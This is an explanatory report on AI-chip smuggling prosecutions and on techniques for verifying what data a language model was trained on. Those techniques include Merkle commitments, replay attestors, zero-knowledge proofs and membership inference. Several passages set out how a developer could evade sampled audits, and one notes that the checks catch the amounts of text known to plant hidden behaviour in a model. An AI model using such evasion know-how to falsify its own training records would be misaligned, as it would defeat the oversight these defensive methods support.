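Operation Gatekeeper is a US investigation that produced some of the first convictions for smuggling AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case unsealed in December 2025. The Covering Katy News article *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hao Global had been inactive for ten years before it began placing orders for Nvidia chips from a vacant office suite. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips couldn't leave the country without a licence, then sent them abroad with paperwork describing them as ordinary computer servers.

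Customer screening seems to have failed worst here. A dormant company with a fake address and tens of millions of dollars to spend should have worried the supplier. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that more than $50 million of the money came from companies and people with ties to China, though the supplier may not have been able to see that.

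The usual headline figure, $160 million, is the value of what Hsu bought or tried to buy. About $50 million worth reached China, and prosecutors say they stopped roughly $100 million more. The relabelling charges concern two other people, whom prosecutors link to the same Hong Kong logistics company, although GZERO Media describes the whole $160 million as relabelled. Workers in a New Jersey warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, which would not have changed the key inside each chip. An undercover agent watched them, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

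In October 2026 an FBI investigation led to the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns the California company EarthMade Computer. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the US Department of Justice alleges that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send restricted servers to China. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the paperwork allegedly named permitted end users, while two shipping companies in Malaysia paid more than $176 million. Shipping companies don't usually buy AI servers for themselves. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, comparing the payer's name with the end user's might have raised questions that the declaration alone did not.

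Singapore's authorities have treated false declarations as fraud against the seller. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Singapour : trois hommes inculpés dans une affaire de serveurs* reports that by March 2025 they had charged three men, accusing two of them of falsely telling Super Micro that servers would stay with the authorised end user. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and Singapore did not say whether that broke US export rules. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that a fake property company in Tampa sent 400 older Nvidia chips to China. Fortune (2026) reports that law enforcement stopped two further attempts.

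### Taiwan's 74 servers

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced charges in August 2026 over 130 B300 servers. According to the paperwork, the servers would stay in Taiwan. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that 74 left for Chinese customers through several countries and that customs stopped the other 56, which had been declared as bound for Japan. GZERO Media values the 74 servers at roughly $40 million.

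On paper, this sale had several safeguards. The buyer, Flying Tiger Tech, was on Super Micro's approved list and declared itself the end user, and the order was far above the eight servers that trigger a visit. But the defendants include an Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, and prosecutors have accused some of the inspectors of conspiring with the smugglers. An approved list is unreliable if the people who decide who goes on it are dishonest. Customs officers, who worked for neither company, stopped the last 56 servers.

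Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants, while Stan reports nine. Eight are charged with breach of trust and forgery over the exports, and the ninth allegedly siphoned money from a distributor.

Other servers have turned up in China after an apparently ordinary sale. In late November 2026, the server maker Gigabyte said that one found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had been shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte's record of the shipment may well be accurate, but it doesn't cover what happened after delivery.

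### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Shilov writes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that it grew out of an offshore unit of a Chinese gaming firm. Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Renting chips abroad to a Chinese company was generally legal before the new rule of November 2026, but investigators suspect that Megaspeed moved chips to China without a licence, which was illegal.

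MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the government's timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and made an on-site check with Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal case. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The chips could have been awaiting shipment to China, or installation once the building had power.

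The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, according to the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The listing is not a conviction, and prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press findings that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia has said that it counted every chip, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any.

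"Every chip" could mean every chip at the sites, in which case the count could be accurate even if 50,000 chips were missing, or every chip that Megaspeed had bought, in which case the total should be close to 136,000. The gap might also have an innocent explanation. Some chips might have been in storage, at sites Nvidia didn't visit, or delivered after the count. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the serial numbers of the chips sold with those the inspectors saw, and account for each chip the inspectors hadn't seen.

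Even a complete match would show only where the chips were on the day of the count. Repeated surprise counts would be more convincing, particularly if an outsider did them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result, and in November 2026 it emerged that Huang had had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly questioned whether Nvidia knew its client and made a robust effort to prevent leakage.

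### A false customer at the factory

Diversion can begin before a chip leaves the factory. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found silicon made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei AI accelerator. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the silicon. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

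TSMC may have made more than two million of the pieces of silicon for this Huawei product. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that figure in March 2025 and attributed it to government officials.

A registry that began at the factory wouldn't have helped much, because Sophgo really was the first owner and the false claim was about who the chips were for. TechInsights could expose this because a chip's design and method of manufacture are visible under a microscope. Commerce has since made use of this in a January 2025 rule, which presumes that advanced chips from contract factories are restricted unless an approved company vouches for them, in some cases by confirming that the transistor count is below a limit. A packaging company can check the count on the chip itself, but nobody can check a text's licence from the text alone.

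### Checking a buyer against its electricity

Company-1's declarations could have failed a simpler test of whether it had enough data-centre capacity to run the servers. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports officials' view that OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space, which it didn't have. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

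The officials' number looks about right. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought around 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Ten thousand H100s need roughly 10 megawatts, so 80,000 would need about 80 megawatts, and B200s use more power each. The indictment similarly alleges that Company-1 couldn't store or use the quantities it was buying.

Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and said that start-ups can use the servers to raise money for data-centre space. This defence has some merit, because companies often order chips before a building is ready, and a seller that insisted on a finished data centre would turn away honest customers. But it becomes less convincing with every delivery. A buyer with no power supply might reasonably order its first thousand chips, but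 a seller could hold back the next ten thousand until the first were running.

Evidence of capacity also has to come from someone other than the buyer. The group allegedly produced false leases as evidence that Company-1 had enough space. An electricity company's record of a grid connection would be harder to fake, and a visit could confirm that the site was drawing power.

Like the ceiling on palm oil waste, this check won't catch a cheat who stays below the limit. A buyer with a real 100-megawatt site could order enough chips to fill it, install half of them, and send the rest to China.

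### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Half of the method starts from known allegations, using roughly this sum:

total smuggled ≈ alleged diversion × share that is real ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

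The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that comes from Super Micro and Megaspeed, so Epoch AI discounts both. It assumes that 50–100% of the Super Micro servers and 0–100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. Taking the midpoints leaves about 190,000, and removing a fifth of that for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000.

The total depends most on the last step, which is estimating how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is about a quarter, which would make the total about 600,000. If only 10% comes to light, the total is 1.5 million, and if 80% does, it is 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar range, from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI bases the detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%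 for this rate, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

The other half of the method is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers that journalists have found by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports, which gives a middle estimate of 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

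The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, have made similar estimates:

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25, including CNAS's 2024 figure | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

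The three estimates agree less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk based its figure for 2025 on the CNAS work and Epoch AI borrowed some of the same assumptions about sellers. None of the three estimates covers the silicon that TSMC made for Huawei's accelerators, or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Public records confirm far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. In Chinese purchasing contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, it found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. If the shipped chips cost about $30,000 each, as those 56 did, the two searches together found about 500. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named, and its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that buyers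 often hide the chips inside large orders for many products. The searches therefore give a minimum, which is probably far below the true total.

The data company WireScreen searched more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records. Costello (2026) reports that the search led to 374 companies and that some notices openly named restricted Nvidia chips. The notices are good evidence of demand, but they don't show that anyone delivered the chips, and WireScreen sells this kind of data.

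Bloomberg, as relayed by Engadget, looked at data-centre capacity and found that operators in western China were building sites that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. US officials now think that at least that many chips have reached China. Planned space alone is weak evidence, though, because a company may plan a building for chips it never gets, which is the reason Nvidia gave in defending OBON.

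Finding a chip in China may become weaker evidence of smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. But if legal deliveries begin, investigators will need a chip's serial number and sales history to tell whether it was smuggled.

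### How often smuggling succeeds

In Taiwan, 57% of the servers got out before customs stopped the rest. About 31% by value of the chips that Hsu bought or tried to buy reached China. The true success rate of smuggling is probably higher, because these figures come only from schemes that investigators discovered, but there is no way to tell from these cases how much higher.

The cases also can't show how often paperwork is honest. False declarations appear in nearly every prosecution because they are often the offense being prosecuted, and nobody announces the shipments that stayed at their declared destination. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and on the same basis its upper estimate would be about 7%. So most chips probably did stay where the rules allowed. But large American companies own many of those chips and have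 little reason to smuggle them. The share of false declarations could be much higher among new cloud companies in Southeast Asia that place very large orders.

For the same reason, the cases don't show how many honest companies would fail the checks that now look obvious. Company-1 was a little-known buyer that placed big orders without enough electrical power to run the chips, but some real start-ups also fit that description. To find out how useful these warning signs are, someone would have to follow up a random sample of ordinary sales, including those that raised no suspicion.

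## Recording a training run so that its data can be checked

In the smuggling cases, people exposed false paperwork by comparing it with servers, serial numbers or a power supply. An auditor has much less to check claims against when examining a finished AI model, so a developer that wants others to believe its claims about training data has to make records during the run. These records have to establish which files the developer chose, which is easy, and that it trained the model on those files and no others.

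### Committing to four documents

A hash commitment is a file's hash, published in advance to fix the file's content without revealing it. Suppose a developer wants to commit to a dataset of four documents, A, B, C and D. It could hash them together as one file, but then it would have to reveal all four to prove anything about one of them. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this:

1. The developer hashes each document separately, which gives the hashes a, b, c and d.
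2. It joins a to b and hashes the result to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab to cd and hashes the result to get a single hash, called the root, which it publishes.

If a verifier later asks whether C was in the dataset, the developer hands over C and the hashes d and ab. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. A match shows that C was in the dataset, because nobody has a practical way to find a different document that leads to the same root. The verifier never reads A, B or D. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so for a dataset of a billion documents, the developer supplies only about 30 hashes along with the document.

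But the root doesn't show what data the developer trained on. The developer could publish it and then train on A, B, C, D and a pirated novel, or on the novel alone, and the proof for C would still be valid.

### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a "proof of training data" to close this gap. It is a protocol that a developer will very probably pass if it reports the dataset it used, and very probably fail if it reports any other. The developer gives the verifier a training-run transcript, which includes the data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

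The verifier could rerun the whole transcript and compare the final weights, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for checks that need less computing power.

Their first check is on the seed, a number from which the training software generates the random starting weights and the random order of the data. The developer has to calculate it from the dataset:

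seed = hash(hash of document 1, hash of document 2, …, hash of the last document, r)

The developer picks r, a short random number, so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed also depends on the data. If the developer later replaces a pirated novel in the declared dataset with a licensed one, the seed changes completely, and the checkpoints no longer match the starting weights and data order that the seed produces. Without this dependence, a developer could work backwards from a finished model to an innocent-looking transcript. For example, it could claim that training began at weights very close to the final ones, or design documents that push the weights to the values it wants.

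The second check is on the checkpoints. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, and Choi and colleagues measure this as:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Memorisation of a passage is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on that passage, so if these are 3.0 and 2.8, the memorisation is 0.2. In an honest transcript, memorisation is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, then fades. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped the passage, this peak should be missing.

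Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and also on models with up to 1 billion. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% of the original training compute. The checks detected transcripts that combined two different runs or listed more data than the developer had used.

Undeclared additions are harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of a text it doesn't know about. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code, equal to 5% of the declared data, to one of the run's 18 segments. The memorisation test missed it, but the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and retraining from the previous checkpoint confirmed that something was wrong. A smaller addition in a few segments would go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations,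 so it can't support the claim "trained only on licensed text".

The protocol also requires the verifier to see the data, the weights and the code, which many developers would refuse to share. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

### Why replays don't match

Retraining a segment would be a much stronger test if it always gave exactly the same weights. On ordinary systems it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost to rounding and the answer is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the answer is 1.01. GPUs split long sums into thousands of pieces, and different types of GPU combine the pieces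 in different orders.

A verifier who reruns a training step on other hardware therefore has to accept small differences in the result. Someone who is cheating can hide a small addition among those differences, much as a thief can hide stolen plutonium within the measurement error.

The company Gensyn removed the differences by fixing the order of every sum. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting language model, which has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the full dataset, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer GPU or an Apple computer and should get the same bits, so even one undeclared document in that step would show up.

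Training this way took about 28 days on 48 H100s and was roughly five times slower than with well-optimised standard software. At about 4.7 million tokens per step, the run had around 85,000 steps to check, and the plan is for many independent auditors to take a few each. This approach suits a company willing to publish everything, which most commercial developers aren't.

### Training Witnesses

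Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replay a small random sample of steps while the model is still training. A program called an attestor runs alongside the training software on the developer's own computers and records each step as follows:

1. Before the step, it records a compressed sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's state (the running averages that help decide how far to adjust each weight) and hashes of the data about to go in.
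2. After the step, it records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new state.
3. It calculates a pseudorandom number from everything recorded so far and a secret of its own. With the setting that Liu and Sharma used, this number selects about one step in 100 for replay.
4. If it selects the step, it restores the earlier weights and state, reruns the step using the declared training program and data, and compares the results.
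5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and discards the signing key.

The developer has to finish each step before learning whether the attestor has selected it for replay, so it can't cheat only on the steps that won't be replayed. The hashes link the records into a chain, so changing record 500 would break its link with record 501. The attestor also requires each step to start with the weights the previous step ended with, because otherwise the developer could train on something else between two records. Finally, the attestor measures the size of the training program, because a program with a pirated library built in wouldn't need to load the library as data.

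The sketch saves time and space, because recording billions of weights in full at every step would be too slow. The attestor multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random table with far fewer columns and hashes the result. If the result has 20 numbers for each row, a cheat has to alter at least 21 weights to change a row without changing its sketch. During a replay, the attestor also compares one randomly chosen weight directly. The more weights the cheat has altered, the more likely this check is to find an altered one.

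One data hash covers the whole batch and fixes its exact content. Others cover every overlapping window of a set number of tokens, so a verifier can search for a passage inside a longer document. If a scraper removes an article's headline, most of the window hashes still match. A thorough paraphrase would not match either kind of hash.

At the end, the verifier calculates the sketch of the finished model, looks it up in the chain, and checks the signatures and the replay results. This takes far less work than repeating the training.

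Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. These runs used two GPUs, and the attestor can do some of its work while the GPUs exchange data. Large commercial runs use thousands of GPUs, so their overhead is still unknown.

### How much a 1% replay catches

The chance of catching a cheat follows the same formula as the chance of finding missing chips. If the developer falsifies 300 steps, each has a 99% chance of not being replayed, and the chance that none of them is replayed is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The attestor therefore catches at least one about 95% of the time. This simplified calculation assumes that replaying a false step always exposes it. A cheat who alters the weights without changing the sketch is less likely to be caught, and Liu and Sharma's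 proof gives a much weaker guarantee for that case.

The experiments substituted, added and removed training text. Detection rates closely matched the theory and were close to 100% for the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to plant hidden behaviour in a model. But the experiments spread the false text evenly over the run, which creates many false steps. A cheat would be harder to catch if they concentrated the false text in fewer steps.

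With steps as large as Gensyn's, a developer could fit about 47 pirated novels of 100,000 tokens each into one step. If it used ten such steps to train on about 470 novels, the attestor would notice only about 10% of the time. Training on 10,000 novels would take 212 false steps and raise the developer's chance of getting caught to 88%. If the attestor replayed 10% of steps, its chance of catching the 470 novels would rise to 65%, but it would need more computing.

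A developer could also repeat the whole run until no false step gets selected. To prevent this, the verifier issues a number that is valid for only one attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that retrying is impractical because it would take about 100 full runs on average, but that doesn't follow from the 1% rate alone. A developer with 300 false steps would need about 20 runs, and one with ten false steps would probably succeed on the first. Preventing this kind of cheating therefore depends mostly on the rule against retries.

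They also attacked the sketch directly. They took an honestly trained model with 100 million parameters and used an optimiser to change its output on chosen text while trying to keep its other behaviour and its sketch the same. Every altered model they report still had a detectably different sketch, and the models whose output on the chosen text changed a lot also became noticeably worse at ordinary text.

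### Checking that something is absent

To show that a passage was in the training data, the verifier needs only the passage and the matching hashes. Whether the verifier can show that a passage was not in the training data depends on how much of the data they can see.

Liu and Sharma consider a developer that publishes its model's weights but not its training data. A verifier who holds a set of test questions can then hash them and look for matches to check that they were not in the training data. Liu and Sharma say the developer must also open the training data for their method to protect more generally against false claims that data was excluded.

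A missing hash rules out only an exact copy. An author who finds no match for her novel still doesn't know whether the developer used a translation, a summary or a lightly edited version, and nobody can turn the hashes back into text to find out. The claim "trained only on licensed text" is even harder to check, because a verifier can't search for every unlicensed text in the world. The practical way is to go through the documents the developer used and ask about the licence for each one.

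Even full access covers only the recorded run. If the developer further trains an existing model, the record leaves out whatever went into the earlier model. The record also leaves out other runs on the same computers, and to account for those an auditor needs something like the balance of computation described earlier. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all traffic into and out of a data centre to make it harder to extract the results of a hidden run.

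### Trusting the attestor

The attestor holds signing keys on a computer the developer controls. Ideally, a cryptographic proof would show that the attestor had run correctly, but Liu and Sharma's working version uses a faster method called white-box cryptography, which hides the keys inside scrambled code. Users have to trust that the developer can't extract the keys, copy the attestor, or change what it does without breaking the record. They also have to trust whoever publishes the approved versions of the attestor.

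This seems weaker than a chip's attestation, which depends on a key held in hardware. The developer can study its own copy of the attestor for as long as it likes. The attestor also shares some of its working environment with the developer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against interference there "best-effort".

They acknowledge that they haven't done a full professional security audit, but they did give the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and told it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. After eight hours it had not succeeded. That is mildly reassuring, but a company with a billion-dollar model to protect could afford a much longer attempt with more agents and human experts.

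An auditor can avoid relying on such a program by choosing the steps itself. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for a client that pays another company to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further on the client's data. The company first commits to hashes of its records and checkpoints. The auditor then uses fresh random numbers to select steps and replays them. Because the company commits first, it can't rewrite its records to suit the selection, but it must store many checkpoints and let the auditor inspect them.

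In a short run, a small sample can miss falsified steps. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of catching a company that falsified one step is 5%. The chance rises to 23% for five falsified steps and 41% for ten.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by sampling more heavily from steps where the loss or weights changed unusually. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the company had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. When the company had skipped some steps instead, the records looked normal and the audit took 38% longer than with plain random sampling. The tests also overstate the method's performance, because the researchers knew which steps were false when they set the sample sizes.

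### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For training, the statement would be roughly "running this procedure on the dataset with this root produces these weights". The developer could prove it without showing anyone the documents or the weights.

To build the proof, the developer writes each calculation in the run as equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate values. It must then answer random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a method for checking the long sums in a neural network. Sumcheck can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds of challenges.

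A complete zero-knowledge proof covers every training step. If a developer falsified one step out of 85,000, replaying 1% of the steps would miss it 99% of the time, whereas the proof would almost certainly fail verification. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without trusting an attestor or a chipmaker.

Making the proof takes a lot of computing resources because the system has to account for all the intermediate values. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which the software has to process one layer at a time. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that training is much harder to prove than answering a single query, because it runs for so long and each step depends on the one before.

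Proofs of training take less computation than they did in the early systems. *zkDL* (2023) and Kaizen (2024) were limited to small networks. Two newer systems, VeriLoRA and the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), can prove steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a property of the finished model instead of the training steps.

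| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a text | 1.1–13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds |

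The times are not directly comparable, because the systems used different hardware and types of network. VeriLoRA's times are the most informative for large models. Each proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step it verifies, so proving 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take roughly 34 to 69 hours on one GPU. That might be acceptable for a hospital or a bank. At the same ratio, proving a full training run that takes a month would take 83 years on the same hardware, or require much more hardware.

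Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by leaving the training data out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. An unusually good score on a novel might suggest that the model trained on it (the idea behind membership inference), but the proof establishes only the score.

Replay takes far fewer resources than a zero-knowledge proof if the developer is willing to let an auditor see everything. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that replaying a step was about 220 times more efficient than an early zero-knowledge proof. Zero-knowledge systems also tend to alter the calculation to make it easier to prove, for example by rounding numbers. Akgül and colleagues found that this raised their models' perplexity, a measure of prediction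 error, by 2–3%.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that the proofs still reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the verifier has to know what the developer claims to have run.

Zero-knowledge proofs could help show that a dataset excludes certain material, though. In a system called ZkAudit, the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether any document shares a 50-word passage with a book on a forbidden list, and the developer answers with a proof. The calculation still needs the training data, but only the developer has to see it. The auditor would still have to specify in advance what counts as a copy.

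### Signed pipeline records

A signed pipeline record is the cheapest option. The system that trains the model hashes the data, code, settings and finished weights, then signs a document listing the hashes. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that companies check such records before letting a model into their own systems, and quarantine any model with missing or inadequate records until someone has looked at it.

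The record can be false even if its signature is valid, because whoever ran the training could have listed one dataset and used another. Relying on the record therefore means trusting whoever made it.

The platform described in *AIBoMGen* deals with this by doing the training and signing the record itself. The developer uploads its data, starting model and settings, but can't run its own code, because the code could falsify the record. In tests, the platform reliably detected changes to the files and added almost nothing to the training time.

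In return, developers lose most of their freedom in how they train models, because the prototype offers only a few approved training methods for fairly simple tasks. No company would build a frontier language model that way today. Users also have to trust whoever runs the platform. *AIBoMGen* suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back it. That might work within one country, but a foreign rival would find it less convincing.

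For most companies, a signed record combined with occasional replays is probably the best value currently. The record shows what the developer claims, and the replays discourage the developer from lying. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for small fine-tuning jobs with data that nobody else may see, such as medical records.

### Accurate records of unlawful data

A developer could scrape 1,000 articles without permission, label them all "licensed", train on exactly those articles and pass every check described here, including a zero-knowledge proof. Akgül and colleagues include the licence for each source in their commitment, but the developer itself declares that licence. The commitment does stop the developer from changing the declaration later, which could be useful in court.

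The problem can also arise without dishonesty. Researchers at Stanford University found many images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models. Even a perfect record of training on LAION-5B would not have shown that some of its images were illegal.

Allen and colleagues describe oracles, systems that can prove that a program fetched its data from a particular website. An oracle could show that an article came from a newspaper's site and not from a pirate library, but not that the newspaper had agreed to let anyone train on it. The newspaper could confirm its agreement by signing the same hashes as the developer, much as both sides of a transfer are meant to sign for the same quantity under UNTP. But the newspaper might not own the rights to a freelancer's article, and someone would have to read the contract to find out.

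## Testing a finished model for traces of its training data

An author who suspects that a company trained a language model on her novel usually has no training-run transcript, or none that she trusts. She can still feed text into the finished model and see how well it predicts each word. Membership inference uses such predictions to test statistically whether a text was in a model's training data.

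### Familiar text and used text

A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The tester notes the probability of each token that actually came next and combines them:

loss = −average of ln(probability of each actual token)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is 1.15. If the developer trains the model on this passage and the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.25, the loss falls to 0.95. The simplest test marks a text as training data if its loss is below some limit, such as 1.0 in this example.

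But loss is also low for any text that is easy to predict. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that a model could still complete word for word after researchers had filtered matching text out of its training data. One is a run of dates, in which "Saturday, December 20, Sunday," leads to "December 21". If the model gives each token in such a list a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.11, so the test marks the list as used even if the developer never collected it. An unusual poem that the developer did use might have a loss of 3, and the test would miss it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the high false-positive rate of loss tests (the share of unused texts they wrongly mark as used) to this effect of predictability on loss.

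A better test takes the model's loss on the text and subtracts the loss of a reference model, a second model trained without the text. Both models have a low loss on the list of dates, so the difference is close to zero.

Researchers often grade these tests by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. AUC summarizes performance across every possible cutoff score, including cutoffs that would accuse half of all innocent developers. A more relevant measure for accusations is the share of training texts the test catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of unused ones.

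### The missing comparison

If a test marks the author's novel as used, a judge needs to know how often it would wrongly mark a novel that the developer had not used. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can determine this false positive rate for a large commercial model.

They start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the developer did not train on the text. To make this precise, they imagine that the developer has collected the novel and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test marks the novel when the developer has removed it. Measuring that rate requires training the model repeatedly without the novel. Researchers can do this with a small model of their own, but not with a commercial one,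 because they don't know the rest of its training data or the exact training procedure, and even one retraining would cost too much.

Testers therefore estimate the false-alarm rate by running the test on other texts that the developer can't have used and counting the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which this estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a model that has never seen a certain article still predicts it well in half of all possible training runs, and predicts every other unused article badly. Those other articles produce no false alarms, so the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate for that article is 50%.

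Good stand-ins are also hard to find. Many researchers used texts published after the model's training data ended, but these differ from older texts in topic and style. One benchmark compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after the start of 2023. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that they could tell such groups apart without using the model. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), another team compared texts from the same source and found that the tests barely beat chance on models of up to 12 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a newer benchmark that controls for such differences, reports a best AUC of 0.68.

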